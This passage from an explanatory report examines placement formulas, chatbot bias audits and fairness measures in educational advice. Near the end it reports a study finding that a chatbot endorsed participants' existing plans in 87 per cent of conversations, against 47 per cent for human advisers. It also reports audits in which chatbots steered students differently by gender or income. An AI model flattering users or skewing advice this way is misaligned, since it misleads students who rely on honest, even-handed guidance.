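The departments chose cut-offs that would keep pass rates unchanged, which generally meant placing more students in college-level courses. A college that cared more about its pass rate could have used the same formula to halve the number of students placed in those courses. *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Multiple Measures Assessment* (Kopko, Daniels and Cullinan, 2023), which followed the same students for longer, reports that maths departments were stricter than English departments.

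### What changed in the first term

Between 2016 and 2018 the colleges randomly assigned 12,526 new students to placement by test or by formula. Neither students nor teachers knew which method was used. Each figure in the table's formula column is the test group's average plus the estimated effect.

| First-term outcome | Test | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Placed in college-level maths | 37.6% | 44.2% |
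| Took it | 28.0% | 30.6% |
| Passed it | 15.5% | 17.4% |
| Placed in college-level English | 49.2% | 81.4% |
| Took it | 47.1% | 60.7% |
| Passed it | 29.2% | 36.2% |

Placement rose more than enrolment, partly because students could delay taking the course. About half of the additional students who took English passed, so the English pass rate fell from 62 to 60 per cent. The pass rate across all college-level credits was 64 per cent in the test group and 63 per cent in the formula group, which supports the researchers' claim that wider access did not lower pass rates overall.

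Students in the formula group attempted 1.1 fewer remedial credits, against an average of 3.5. They earned about 0.6 more college credits, against an average of 16.8, but this gain was only borderline statistically significant. The gain was clearer, at 1.3 credits, for students placed by formula in both subjects.

The formula was also more accurate than the test where the two disagreed. Students whom only the formula would have placed in college-level maths passed 61 per cent of their credits in the first term, compared with 44 per cent for those whom only the test would have placed there. In English the figures were 63 and 50 per cent.

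### Which gaps narrowed

The next table shows the share of each group placed in college-level courses, calculated in the same way. Whether a student got a Pell grant stands in for income.

| Group | Maths, test | Maths, formula | English, test | English, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 40% | 51% | 54% | 84% |
| Black | 29% | 34% | 37% | 76% |
| Hispanic | 42% | 45% | 51% | 81% |
| Men | 43% | 44% | 49% | 81% |
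| Women | 34% | 48% | 49% | 83% |
| Pell grant | 33% | 39% | 48% | 77% |
| No Pell grant | 41% | 49% | 50% | 85% |

The Black–White gap in English placement fell from 17 to 8 percentage points, and women went from 9 points behind men in maths to 4 points ahead. But the Black–White gap in maths grew from 11 to 17 points, and Hispanic students went from slightly ahead of White students in maths to 5 points behind. The income gap widened in both subjects.

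Bergman and colleagues corrected for having made 16 such comparisons. The gains for Black students in English and for women in maths remained statistically significant, as did the smaller gain for Hispanic students in maths. The wider Black–White gap in maths did not, so it could be due to chance. Bergman and colleagues also do not list the wider income gap in English among their firm results, although judging by their margins of error, the evidence for it is about as strong as for the Hispanic gain. Kopko and colleagues caution that the income comparisons rely on Pell records, which the colleges had only for students who went on to enrol.

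The results by income are more favourable for credits earned. Pell recipients earned 1.3 more college credits under the formula, while other students earned no more than before. Women gained 1.2 credits, and men gained none. The estimates for Black and Hispanic students were positive, at 0.9 and 0.8 credits, but too imprecise to rule out no effect.

The researchers registered the trial in June 2021, two and a half years after the colleges had finished placing students, and the registry entry refers readers to the paper for the outcomes. Outsiders therefore cannot check which comparisons the researchers had planned.

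### Equally able students with unequal chances

A gap in placement could arise because fewer students in one group are ready for the course, or because the method overlooks students who are. To separate the two, Bergman and colleagues use a measure of disparate impact, which compares students who would do equally well:

Δ = (1 − μ) × (gap among students who would fail) + μ × (gap among students who would pass)

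Δ is a weighted average of two gaps between groups' placement rates, one among students who would pass the course and one among those who would fail. The weights are μ, the share of all students who would pass, and 1 − μ. Suppose that 60 per cent would pass. Among them, a college places 70 per cent of White students and 50 per cent of Black students in the course. Among those who would fail, it places 40 and 30 per cent. Then Δ is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10, or 16 percentage points. If Δ is zero, White and Black students who would get the same result in the course have, on average, the same chance of being placed in it.

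Researchers usually can't calculate this, because they never see how a student sent to a remedial course would have done in the harder one. At one of the seven colleges, however, at least one of the two methods would have put 93 per cent of students in college-level maths and 99 per cent in college-level English. Because of random assignment, the researchers could therefore see how a representative sample of nearly all students did in those courses. For the rest, they assumed first that all would pass and then that all would fail, which gives a range.

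| Placement gap between equally able students (points) | Maths, test | Maths, formula | English, test | English, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White students ahead of Black students | 15–19 | 6–7 | 21 | under 1 |
| White students ahead of Hispanic students | 14–15 | 1–2 | 13 | 0 |
| Men ahead of women | 13–14 | 2 | −3 | under 1 either way |

At this college, the formula was much fairer than the test but still unequal. It cut the total Black–White gap in maths placement from 18 points to 8, and about 6 of those 8 points were a gap between students who were equally likely to pass. The formula relied on test scores and school grades, either of which may understate what some Black students can do.

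The English result is weaker evidence of fairness than it appears. The gap between White and Hispanic students is exactly zero with no margin of error, so the formula apparently put every student in both groups in the college-level course. A formula that admits everyone cannot discriminate between groups, however poorly it predicts. This college was also chosen because the two methods between them admitted almost everyone. Across all seven colleges, the Black–White gap in maths placement grew, so the other colleges might have done worse on this measure.

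### Four and a half years later

Kopko and colleagues tracked the students for nine terms. Those in the formula group were still 2 points more likely to have passed college-level English, but their lead in passing maths had disappeared after the first term. They were no more likely to have earned a degree or certificate. MDRC, a research organisation that worked on the trial, had reported a gain of 7.1 points in English completion among Black students after three terms, larger than for women or for either income group. After nine terms, the gaps in completion between Black and White students, by income and by gender had not measurably narrowed.

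These averages include many students whom the formula placed where the test would have. The formula moved 16 per cent of students up and 10 per cent down in maths, and 44 per cent up and 7 per cent down in English. The table compares the students who were moved with similar students placed by the test alone.

| Effect after nine terms (points) | Took the college-level course | Passed it with a C or better |
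|---|---|---|
| Moved up in maths | +15 | +8 |
| Moved up in English | +14 | +7 |
| Moved down in maths | −16 | −5 |
| Moved down in English | −12 | −7 |

Being moved down hurt students even though the formula had predicted that they were unlikely to pass. Kopko and colleagues conclude that the gains came mainly from letting more students into college-level courses. Similarly, Bergman and colleagues used the trial to estimate that only about 10 per cent of students in maths and 6 per cent in English would earn more credits by starting in a remedial course. The formula predicted students' chances of passing but did not estimate which placement would benefit them more.

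Setting up the formula was expensive, partly because staff had to type in high-school transcripts by hand. Bergman and colleagues put the extra cost at $140 per student, or $40 once the system was in place. Students saved $150 each because they attempted fewer credits, and the total cost, including teaching, fell by $240 per student. The longer follow-up also found a total saving, of $140 per student in 2023 dollars. Bergman and colleagues expect the formula to pay for itself for colleges, but according to the follow-up this is unlikely because colleges teach fewer remedial credits.

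### Replacing teachers' judgement in Wake County

School pupils usually get into advanced maths through a mix of teacher or counsellor recommendation, earlier results and parents' wishes. *Middle School Math Acceleration and Equitable Access to 8th Grade Algebra* (Dougherty, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) reports that officials in Wake County, North Carolina, worried that these recommendations reflected race and family background as well as ability.

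From 2010 the district instead used software from the SAS Institute, whose model is not public. The software used earlier test scores to estimate each pupil's chance of passing the state algebra exam. Pupils with at least a 70 per cent chance got a recommendation for an accelerated track leading to algebra in eighth grade, though families could decline. Nearly 80 per cent of pupils qualified.

*Objective course placement and college readiness* (Dougherty, Goodman and colleagues, 2017) reports that the share of middle-school pupils in accelerated maths rose from 40 to nearly 70 per cent within two years of a switch to placement by test scores. Among pupils with the same scores, the income gap in placement fell to a third of its former size and the racial gap was no longer statistically significant. The overall gaps shrank much less, because a rule based on test scores can correct biased recommendations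 but not the unequal scores that left low-income, Black and Hispanic pupils more likely to fall below the cutoff.

Pupils just above the line were 24 percentage points more likely than those just below it to start the track in seventh grade. The researchers used this difference to estimate the effect of acceleration on pupils near the line, who ranked around the bottom fifth of the district. About 90 per cent of the pupils the rule brought in passed the first course, but only 11 per cent got an A or B. Roughly a third of those still on the track left it each year. Only about 40 per cent of those who reached algebra in eighth grade passed the exam, though the forecast had put their chance of passing at 70 per cent.

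Although pupils had access on equal terms, acceleration raised the chance of taking Precalculus by eleventh grade by 41 percentage points for better-off pupils and 34 for girls, but by almost nothing for low-income pupils or boys. The exact figures are uncertain because the samples are small, but the income gap was already large by eighth grade, when about half of the low-income pupils and nearly 90 per cent of the others were still on the accelerated track. The district had offered optional tutoring to pupils just above the cutoff, but the researchers had little clear evidence of how many used it.

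In 2014, Wake County adopted a different acceleration scheme, which began with nominations. Lenard (2017) reported in *Math Acceleration in WCPSS Elementary and Middle Schools* that boys, Asian pupils and pupils labelled gifted were over-represented among those who were nominated, who qualified and who were accelerated.

### Conditions behind the gains

The New York formula was compared with a placement test that predicted poorly, particularly in English. The formula made less difference in maths, partly because the test was a better predictor there and partly because the maths departments set stricter cut-offs. A college with a good test, or one that already considers school grades, would have less to gain from a formula.

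The formula also had better data than the test, but only about students whom the old system had admitted. Bergman and colleagues checked how much this matters at the college where they could see nearly everyone's results. They measured the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. An English model trained only on students the test would have admitted scored 0.39, which is worse than the 0.25 from guessing 50 per cent for every student. A model trained on everybody scored 0.23. In maths the two models were almost equally accurate.

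Mistakenly moving a student up to the college-level course also did fairly little harm. A modest majority of the students whom the formula moved up passed, and those who failed lost tuition and time. But the remedial course also took tuition and time, and many students who started there never reached the college-level one, so on average moving up was worth the risk. The same error rate would be harder to accept in software that recommends a major or a college, where a mistake can take years to undo.

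The formula did the most harm when it lowered students' placements, which a college can forbid. MDRC reports that colleges in a similar trial in Minnesota and Wisconsin set their rules so that no student was placed lower than under the old system. More students there took and passed college-level maths and English.

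## Do chatbots give different advice to different students?

New York's placement formulas used a few facts about each student and left out race, gender and income. A chatbot works from whatever a student types, and her wording can reveal her gender or her family's income even if she doesn't mean to. Researchers have found that chatbots advise students differently because of such details, but how much depends on the model, the wording and what else the student writes. There is no good evidence yet on whether the differences change what students choose.

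### How common the advice has become

In June 2026 ByteDance joined Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu in offering free college application advice in China, according to Zhang (2026), in *AI plays growing role in college applications after gaokao*. On 13 June the Ministry of Education relaunched its own free service, Sunshine Gaokao. Students enter their elective subjects and exam ranking, and the service recommends options using past admissions data from universities across the country.

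iiMedia Research, a Chinese market-research company, expected more than 92 million people to use AI application tools in 2026. About 13 million people sit the gaokao each year, so that forecast must include many parents and other relatives. The company also reported that 78.4 per cent of candidates had used AI to search for universities or draw up an application plan, and that more than 60 per cent of parents treated AI recommendations as a key reference. Zhang does not explain how iiMedia chose its respondents, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

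The reporter He interviewed a ride-hailing driver in Guangzhou who could not afford a consultant for his son and used several chatbots instead. "Before, we only knew about universities near home," he said. This is the best case for such tools, because they can supply the information his son lacked. Other families were warier. An IT worker told Zhang that the decision was too important to leave to AI, and an industry commentator warned that chatbots sometimes invent majors.

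Figures from elsewhere are patchier. *How AI is influencing students' university decisions* (Seith, 2026), a report for the education magazine Tes, cites research in which AI had influenced the university decisions of nearly a quarter of international-school students. *AI Studies*, from the French college aivancity, reports that 46 per cent of high-school students have used AI in connection with college applications, but that could include students who only wanted help with an essay.

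### How an audit works

An audit of a chatbot usually has four steps:

1. Write a request for advice, such as "I am a student and I don't know which degree to choose."
2. Make copies that differ in one detail, such as the student's gender.
3. Send each copy many times, because an LLM can answer the same request differently each time.
4. Turn the answers into numbers and compare the copies.

The third step is easy to neglect. If a chatbot's list of majors changes when the word "male" becomes "female", the cause may be gender or the usual variation between answers. Auditors therefore need to repeat each prompt many times, or compare copies of it that should get the same advice.

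### Changing the endings of Italian words

In some languages, grammar reveals a student's gender even if the student doesn't mention it. An undecided man writing in Italian calls himself "uno studente" and "indeciso", while a woman writes "una studentessa" and "indecisa". *Beyond Names* (Benedetto, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these endings alone change the advice. The requests were for five degree courses and included no information about grades or interests. Some versions replaced the gendered ending with an asterisk or a special symbol.

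The table shows the first answers from one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to two otherwise identical requests.

| Place on list | Weight | Masculine endings | Feminine endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Computer engineering | Computer engineering |
| 2 | 4 | Economics and management | Economics and management |
| 3 | 3 | Medicine | Nursing |
| 4 | 2 | Communication sciences | Language mediation |
| 5 | 1 | Biotechnology | Psychology |

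To measure how far a list leans towards science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), the researchers added up the weights of its STEM courses:

STEM score = 5s₁ + 4s₂ + 3s₃ + 2s₄ + s₅

Here s₁ is 1 if the first course on the list is a STEM subject and 0 if it isn't, and the later courses are coded the same way. The score runs from 0 to 15. The Italian education ministry's classification counts engineering and biology as STEM but not medicine. If biotechnology belongs with biology, the man's list scores 6 and the woman's scores 5.

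The two scores are close even though three of the five courses differ. The score also doesn't reflect the change from medicine to nursing, because both courses fall under medicine, though many students would consider this the most important difference. So the audit could understate some differences.

Each model received 6,570 requests, judging by the paper's arithmetic. The researchers measured the distance between the groups' scores, meaning the average amount one group's scores would have to move to match the other's. If every feminine request scored one point lower than its masculine counterpart, the distance would be 1. These are the distances for requests without a first name, across all eleven models.

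| Wording of the request | Masculine vs feminine | Masculine vs neutral |
|---|---|---|
| "I am a student…" | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| "My son/daughter…" | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| "You are a student…" | 2.62 | 0.55 |
| All three together | 1.20 | 0.33 |

Most of the overall gap comes from the third wording, which real students are least likely to use. Those requests told the model that it was a student and asked which degrees it was considering, so it was playing a student rather than advising one. This is a good reason not to use LLMs to simulate students. When students described themselves, the gap was half a point out of 15, about as much as moving one STEM course up one place in half of the lists. Some of that is probably noise, since the masculine and neutral requests were 0.20 apart.

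Another measure, covering all 14 fields in the ministry's classification, showed a clearer pattern when students described themselves. The models suggested much the same subjects for requests with masculine endings as for requests that gave no information about the student. They also suggested much the same subjects for neutral endings as for feminine ones. The models' default advice was apparently close to their advice for men.

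The paper's main finding is that up to 76 per cent of the bias seen with first names also appears when word endings are the only clue to the student's gender. That figure comes from the measure of fields. On the STEM score, the distance was 1.20 with word endings alone and 1.73 with common Italian names added, so the endings produced 69 per cent of the larger distance. Both percentages include the role-play requests. Still, they suggest that an Italian student can't avoid the bias by leaving out her name.

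Men's advice was affected too, because masculine requests got a narrower range of subjects. Smaller models generally had larger gaps than bigger ones from the same company, but newer models were not always better. Claude Sonnet 4 did no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the old GPT-3.5 had one of the smallest gaps on the measure of fields.

### Vague and detailed descriptions

The Italian requests gave the models very little information. Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, tested what happens when models get more. They wrote 900 short descriptions of American school students, ranging from a single line to a full account with grades and attendance. Each had 15 versions, one about "a student" and the others about, for example, a low-income student, an affluent student or a Hispanic male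 student. Six models, in the role of an experienced school counsellor, answered three multiple-choice questions about each version, giving 243,000 answers in total.

The researchers scored the answers from 1 to 4. In college counselling, for example, 1 meant recommending work after school and 4 meant recommending a good university. They measured bias as a group's average score minus the average for "a student".

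Family income mattered most. When the description gave only the label, low-income students scored 0.59 points below "a student" in planning for life after graduation and affluent students scored 0.39 above, a gap of almost a full step on a four-step scale. In college counselling, low-income students scored 0.42 below and affluent students 0.47 above.

The differences were smaller when students were described in more detail. The average size of the bias was 0.19 points with vague descriptions and 0.07 with concrete measures such as grades. For family-income labels, it fell from 0.31 with the label alone to 0.08 with average grades and attendance added.

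Each average compares a group with "a student" and not with another group, so it doesn't quite measure inequality. One model, DeepSeek Reasoner, rated every racial group, including White students, above the unlabelled student. A shift that all groups share would count as bias in the averages without favouring any group. The gap between low-income and affluent students is more worrying, because the two labels moved the scores in opposite directions.

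Poorer students are less likely to go to a good university, so a model told only that a student is poor may reasonably predict the same for her. But that prediction is bad advice, because it can steer her toward the choices poorer students made in the past, just as a recommender trained on those choices can. She may have excellent grades that she didn't think to mention.

Differences in how students write their requests could make the advice less equal in practice than in the audit. A student with a well-informed parent might paste in her grades, favourite courses and budget, while another might write one line about her family's circumstances. Nobody seems to have measured which students write which kind of request.

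Bias also varied by model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the least biased, with no statistically significant difference for 13 of the 14 labels. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had the widest gap between rich and poor students. More detail did not help every model, because DeepSeek Reasoner's ratings stayed 0.29 points above the baseline when descriptions included average grades and attendance. All six models answered with a single letter, whereas a chatbot talking to a student could ask for missing information.

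### Which universities the models suggest

Advice can also differ in which places it mentions. Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Where Should I Study?*, asked three small open models to recommend three universities for a master's degree to each of 360 invented students, one for each combination of 40 nationalities, three genders and three economic classes. Depending on the model, between 52 and 80 per cent of the recommended universities were in the United States or the United Kingdom, which have about 19 per cent of the universities in the ranking that the researchers used.

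India has 46 universities in that ranking. Two of the models recommended none of them, and the third recommended only one. India and Brazil still scored zero on the researchers' measure of how well a country was represented, even when the models were asked for universities within reach of home.

Suggestions also differed by students' social class. The gap was widest with Mistral, whose suggestions had an average prestige score equivalent to about 44th place in the world ranking for "high-class" students and about 513th for "low-class" students. Some of this could be sensible attention to cost, since the request mentioned the student's finances. But the students had asked where they had a good chance of admission, and nothing in the basic request suggested that the poorer ones had lower grades.

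The study's totals don't agree, with 10,800 queries in one place and 21,600 responses in another, and its reference to a paper by "Jane Doe and John Smith" looks like a placeholder. A miscount is unlikely to explain such large US and UK shares, but the small models it tested probably know much less about the world's universities than the large commercial ones do.

### Earlier audits and conflicting results

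*Dissecting Bias of ChatGPT in College Major Recommendations* (Zheng, 2024) was one of the first audits. Zheng, of Plano West Senior High School in Texas, used data from California and asked GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023 to recommend ten majors for students with various test scores and backgrounds. Zheng writes that "an average Asian student is three times more likely" than an African-American student to get a STEM recommendation. That figure is not strictly a probability, because it comes from a score that gives more weight to majors higher on the list, as the Italian one does. By the same measure, students described as disadvantaged scored 30 per cent lower than others.

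The lists in the audit were also unstable. For a student with middling test scores, for example, adding either "male" or "female" to the request changed about half of the ten majors. Large changes in a list are therefore weak evidence of bias unless they are consistently in the same direction.

Audits differ on which racial groups chatbots favour. Zheng found that GPT-3.5 recommended STEM less often to Hispanic students than to students of unstated race. *Bias-Aware AI Chatbot for Engineering Advising at the University of Maryland* (2025) reports that a 2024 audit by Smith and the Institute for Advancing Computing Education found ChatGPT more likely to recommend STEM to Hispanic and Asian students than to Black or White students with the same record. That audit also found that Claude recommended colleges with lower SAT scores and graduate salaries to Black students. Adamczyk and colleagues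 found that, in college counselling, models scored Black girls higher than the unlabelled student when the demographic label was the only information provided.

The results for income are more consistent, at least when the model acts as an adviser. But when Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025), in *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, had four open models make admissions decisions about 30,000 invented applicants, the models favoured poorer applicants over richer ones with the same academic record. The two findings are compatible, since human admissions officers may also give credit for hardship while school counsellors expect less of poor students, but they show that a model's bias on one task is a poor guide to its bias on another.

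The table lists the models in the four main audits of advice.

| Audit | What the models did | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng | Suggested ten majors | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Shailya and colleagues | Suggested three universities | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B |
| Benedetto and colleagues | Suggested five degree courses | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and nano; Claude 3.5 Haiku, 3.5 Sonnet and Sonnet 4; Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Flash 8B and 2.5 Flash Lite |
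| Adamczyk and colleagues | Answered as a school counsellor | GPT-5.2, GPT-5-nano, DeepSeek Chat and Reasoner v3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini Flash 3.5 |

The companies have since replaced most of these models. The last row shows the most recent test, and there appears to be no published audit of the models that students were using at the end of 2026. None of the four tests covers Qwen, Yuanbao or Doubao, the chatbots that Chinese families used for advice that summer. GPT-5.2's result is encouraging, but Benedetto and colleagues found that a newer model is not always better than the one before it, so each model needs its own test.

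### GPT-4 and human advisers

An audit compares the advice a model gives to different students, so it cannot show whether a person would give fairer or better advice. Research has found that teachers also expect less of poorer students than of richer ones with the same achievement. *AI-Augmented Advising* (Lekan and Pardos, 2025) is one of the few studies that directly compare LLM and human advice, but it focuses more on quality than fairness.

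Researchers surveyed 33 first- and second-year students at the University of California, Berkeley, who had not chosen a major. The students described their favourite and least favourite courses, interests, strengths and possible careers. GPT-4, given a list of the university's 111 majors, recommended a major to each student. Each student also received a recommendation from one of 25 professional advisers, who handled one or two students each.

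GPT-4 and the adviser picked the same major for 11 of the 33 students. Some of the advisers had seen GPT-4's answer first, which could have influenced them. Advisers who decided on their own agreed with GPT-4 for 5 of 17 students, compared with 6 of 16 for those who saw its answer first. This difference could easily be due to chance.

Only one adviser considered each student, so the study doesn't show whether two advisers would have agreed more than a third of the time. When GPT-4 and the adviser disagreed, they had often chosen neighbouring subjects, such as mathematics and applied mathematics. The advisers rated GPT-4's recommendations 4.0 out of 5 for helpfulness and its answers to students' questions 3.8. They knew they were rating an AI, and those who volunteered may have been unusually open to AI.

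GPT-4 also recommended computer science more often than the advisers did. It suggested the subject to 10 of the 33 students, while the advisers suggested it to three, or six if a joint degree in computing and business counts. One adviser pointed out that computer science at Berkeley was already oversubscribed and suggested less crowded alternatives. A chatbot that recommends the same popular major to thousands of students could cause the kind of congestion that New York's capped recommendations were designed to prevent.

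Lekan and Pardos then told GPT-4 each student's gender and ethnicity, and whether a parent had worked in STEM. Its recommendation changed for 10 of the 33 students, though it agreed with the advisers as often as before. For a Black woman, the recommendation changed from history to African American studies, while her adviser had suggested political science. For a Latina student, it changed from legal studies, her adviser's choice, to data science. These cases don't establish a pattern, because there were few students and GPT-4's answers can vary from one run to the next. They do show that its advice to individual students can change even when its overall agreement with experts stays about the same.

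The advisers' most common criticisms were that GPT-4's answers lacked nuance and that it should have asked questions before recommending anything. The study used a June 2023 version and let it answer only once. Today's chatbots can hold a longer conversation, so the criticism may be out of date.

### From different answers to different choices

These studies all measure what a model produces. To show that chatbots steer women away from engineering, researchers would also need evidence that women read the advice, believed it and chose differently because of it. Lekan and Pardos did not show their recommendations to the students, and the audits involved no students.

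Students may like a chatbot's advice without acting on it. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this outside education in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. Participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person, and some with nobody. Those who talked to the chatbot found the advice much more convincing and trustworthy than those who talked to a person did. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance.

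This result is a reason not to assume that popularity means influence, but it is not strong evidence that students would ignore a chatbot. People know how much they want to keep £97 better than an 18-year-old knows what a statistics degree involves. The experiment could also have missed a small effect.

The researchers also asked the model the donation question on its own, and it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was about £37, almost the same as the human advisers' suggestions. The model had adapted to the person it was talking to, so an audit based on its answer to a single test question would have been a poor guide to its advice.

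The chatbot also endorsed what the participant was doing in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers. If it does the same with degree choices, it will encourage a student from rural Ningxia who plans to study history to do so, and a student whose parents suggested finance to study finance, leaving the gap between them unchanged. An audit that leaves out students' own preferences, as the Italian one did, can't detect this.

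No completed trial appears to have followed students from a chatbot's advice to the courses or colleges they chose. The nearest is a registered Danish trial, *Can AI Guidance Improve University Programme Decisions?*, which randomly assigns people to use either an AI chatbot or ug.dk, the country's official education guide. Its outcomes include how participants' first-choice programmes match their chances of admission and how confident they are in their choice. It has not reported results.

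Other trials measure only beliefs or stated preferences. Hertweck (2026), in *AI and Study Choice*, registered a trial in Germany in which a chatbot interviews students about their plans and gives randomly chosen ones personalised guidance or examples of institutions. It is meant to measure changes in students' beliefs about their educational futures. In *Experimental Study on the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 93 university students in China played job seekers with or without AI, so the study tested career preferences in an imagined situation.

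Researchers could run a better trial by offering a chatbot to randomly chosen applicants and comparing the results for rural and urban students, or for men and women. They could measure those results as Ye's experiment in Ningxia did, using provincial records to see where students applied and enrolled after being offered advice.

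## Can a recommender be made fair, and will students follow it?

The chatbot audits measured differences in advice between groups, but a difference is not always unfair. If more men than women want to study engineering, a good adviser will recommend it to more men. Computer scientists have proposed several precise definitions of fairness, and a useful recommender usually can't satisfy all of them. They have also built recommenders that correct for gender. In the two experiments described below, participants on average liked the corrected advice less.

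### Three measures of fairness

Suppose software decides whether to recommend computing to each student. Let R be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and let A be the student's gender.

Equal recommendation rates, usually called demographic parity, means that the same share of each group gets the recommendation:

Pr(R = 1 | A = woman) = Pr(R = 1 | A = man)

The four-fifths rule in American employment guidelines, quoted in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018), is a looser version. It requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate.

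Equal error rates, or equalized odds, also takes account of a result, Y. Here Y is 1 if the student would do well in computing and 0 if not:

Pr(R = 1 | A = woman, Y = y) = Pr(R = 1 | A = man, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed a fairness measure that requires women and men to be equally likely to get the recommendation among students who would do well, and also among students who would not. A perfect predictor always satisfies this measure, but it recommends the two groups at different rates whenever one group would do better than the other.

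Equal treatment compares a woman and a man who are alike in everything else the software has on record. If X stands for those other facts, then:

Pr(R = 1 | A = woman, X = x) = Pr(R = 1 | A = man, X = x), for every x

Auditors test this when they change a student's gender in a prompt and nothing else.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a more demanding version, which asks what advice the same person would have received if she had belonged to the other group:

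Pr(R(woman) = 1 | A = woman, X = x) = Pr(R(man) = 1 | A = woman, X = x)

R(man) is the recommendation a female student would have got if she had been a man, allowing for everything else in her life that would have been different. A girl who has never tried programming might have tried it if she had been a boy, so comparing her with a boy who has never tried it could miss the unfairness.

Nobody can observe the life a student would have had with a different gender, so judging whether a recommender is counterfactually fair depends on assumptions about what gender causes. Rosenblatt (2022) argued in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that counterfactual fairness amounts to equal recommendation rates across groups. Silva (2024), who helped write the original definition, replied in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that recommendation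 rates describe groups, while the definition concerns individuals. Even if a recommender has equal rates, it is possible to find causal assumptions that fit the data and under which it is unfair to individuals.

### Why the measures conflict

The invented example below uses the simpler version of equal treatment. Sixty of 100 men and 30 of 100 women have shown an interest in programming. Among both men and women, 80 per cent of the interested students would do well in computing, as would 20 per cent of the others.

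One recommender suggests computing to every interested student, 60 men and 30 women. Another also makes 90 recommendations but gives 45 to each group, so it drops 15 interested men and adds 15 women who have shown no interest, choosing both at random.

| Share who get the recommendation (men / women) | Recommend to interested students | Equalise the rates |
|---|---|---|
| All students | 60% / 30% | 45% / 45% |
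| Interested students | 100% / 100% | 75% / 100% |
| Students with no interest | 0% / 0% | 0% / 21% |
| Students who would do well | 86% / 63% | 64% / 71% |
| Students who would not | 27% / 10% | 20% / 29% |

Equalising the rates breaks equal treatment, because an interested man now has a 75 per cent chance of the recommendation and a woman with the same interest is certain to get it. Any recommender that treats men and women alike suggests computing to some share *a* of interested students and some share *b* of the others. The rate is then 0.6a + 0.4b for men and 0.3a + 0.7b for women, so the gap is 0.3(a − b). The gap is zero only if a equals b, which means ignoring students' interests.

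Neither recommender has equal error rates. The one based on interest misses 14 of the 38 women who would do well and 8 of the 56 men who would. Equalising the recommendation rates by choosing extra women at random adds 15 women, but only about 3 of the 14 who were missed. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) recounts that Hardt and colleagues criticised demographic parity for allowing this kind of random selection.

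*Beyond Parity* (Yao and Huang, 2017) uses course recommendation as its main example and concludes that equal recommendation rates make sense only when preferences are unrelated to gender. *Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models* (2019) finds that a measure closely related to equal error rates, which covers only students with a good result, allows historical bias to continue. This is a serious problem for course recommenders, because one that predicted every past choice perfectly would make no errors for either group and so would count as fair.

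The direction of the errors matters too. If software underrates women's interest in science courses by half a point and overrates men's by half a point, its errors are the same size for both groups, but women will see fewer science courses. Yao and Huang therefore proposed separate measures for the size and the direction of errors.

### Ways to correct a recommender

The simplest correction is to drop gender from the data. This often achieves little because other data reveal gender, as the example of physics and psychology students showed. In a recommender based on likes, liking a lingerie brand could also reveal it.

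Designers can also rebalance the training data. If 20 of 100 women in the records chose engineering, entering each of those 20 twice raises the share from a fifth to a third (40 of 120). The software will then find more engineers among the past students who resemble a new female student. Rebalancing can also help when the records are accurate but unbalanced. Yao and Huang simulated 400 students rating 300 courses honestly, and the predictions still became less fair when few of the women enjoyed science or when women rated few science courses.

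A third method removes gender from what the software has learned. Many recommenders describe each student by a list of numbers, p. The designers average the lists of all the women and all the men, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to a length of 1. This gives a gender direction, v. They then remove the part of each student's list that lies along it:

p′ = p − (p · v)v

For example, if the average woman is (2, 5) and the average man is (2, 1), the groups differ only in the second number, so the method sets it to zero and a student at (3, 4) becomes (3, 0). If that number partly reflected how much she likes biology, the software loses that information too.

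Designers can instead penalise unfairness during training, much as researchers did with risk models. Yao and Huang found that such penalties lowered accuracy only slightly, but that reducing one kind of unfairness could make another worse.

### The Maryland experiment

*When Biased Humans Meet Debiased AI* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether students want advice corrected for bias. The researchers trained a recommender on 16,619 Facebook users who had listed a college major. One model learned to describe each user with 100 numbers, based on 3.5 million likes of things including books, films and brands. A second model used those numbers to predict the user's major from a list of 1,380, which included joke entries such as "Defense Against the Dark Arts".

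The researchers made the debiased version by removing the gender direction before the second step. They compared it with a "gender-aware" version, which advised each student using only the majors of other students of the same gender. The gender-aware version was therefore more gendered than ordinary software that leaves gender out.

On past records, the debiased version was fairer and slightly more accurate than the gender-aware one, a result the researchers describe as "fairness for free". But neither version predicted majors well. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the debiased version's top three suggestions scored 0.0024 and the gender-aware version's scored 0.0016. If each user had one major, three majors picked at random would score about 0.0015.

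The researchers then recruited 202 students at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. Each student rated 48 well-known items and got three suggested majors from a randomly assigned version of the recommender. The gender-aware version suggested computer science and mechanical engineering only to men, while the debiased version suggested computer science to men and women about equally often. A suggestion scored 1 if the student would consider it, 0.5 if the student was unsure and 0 if not. The average score was 0.372 for the gender-aware version and 0.279 for the debiased one, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.01).

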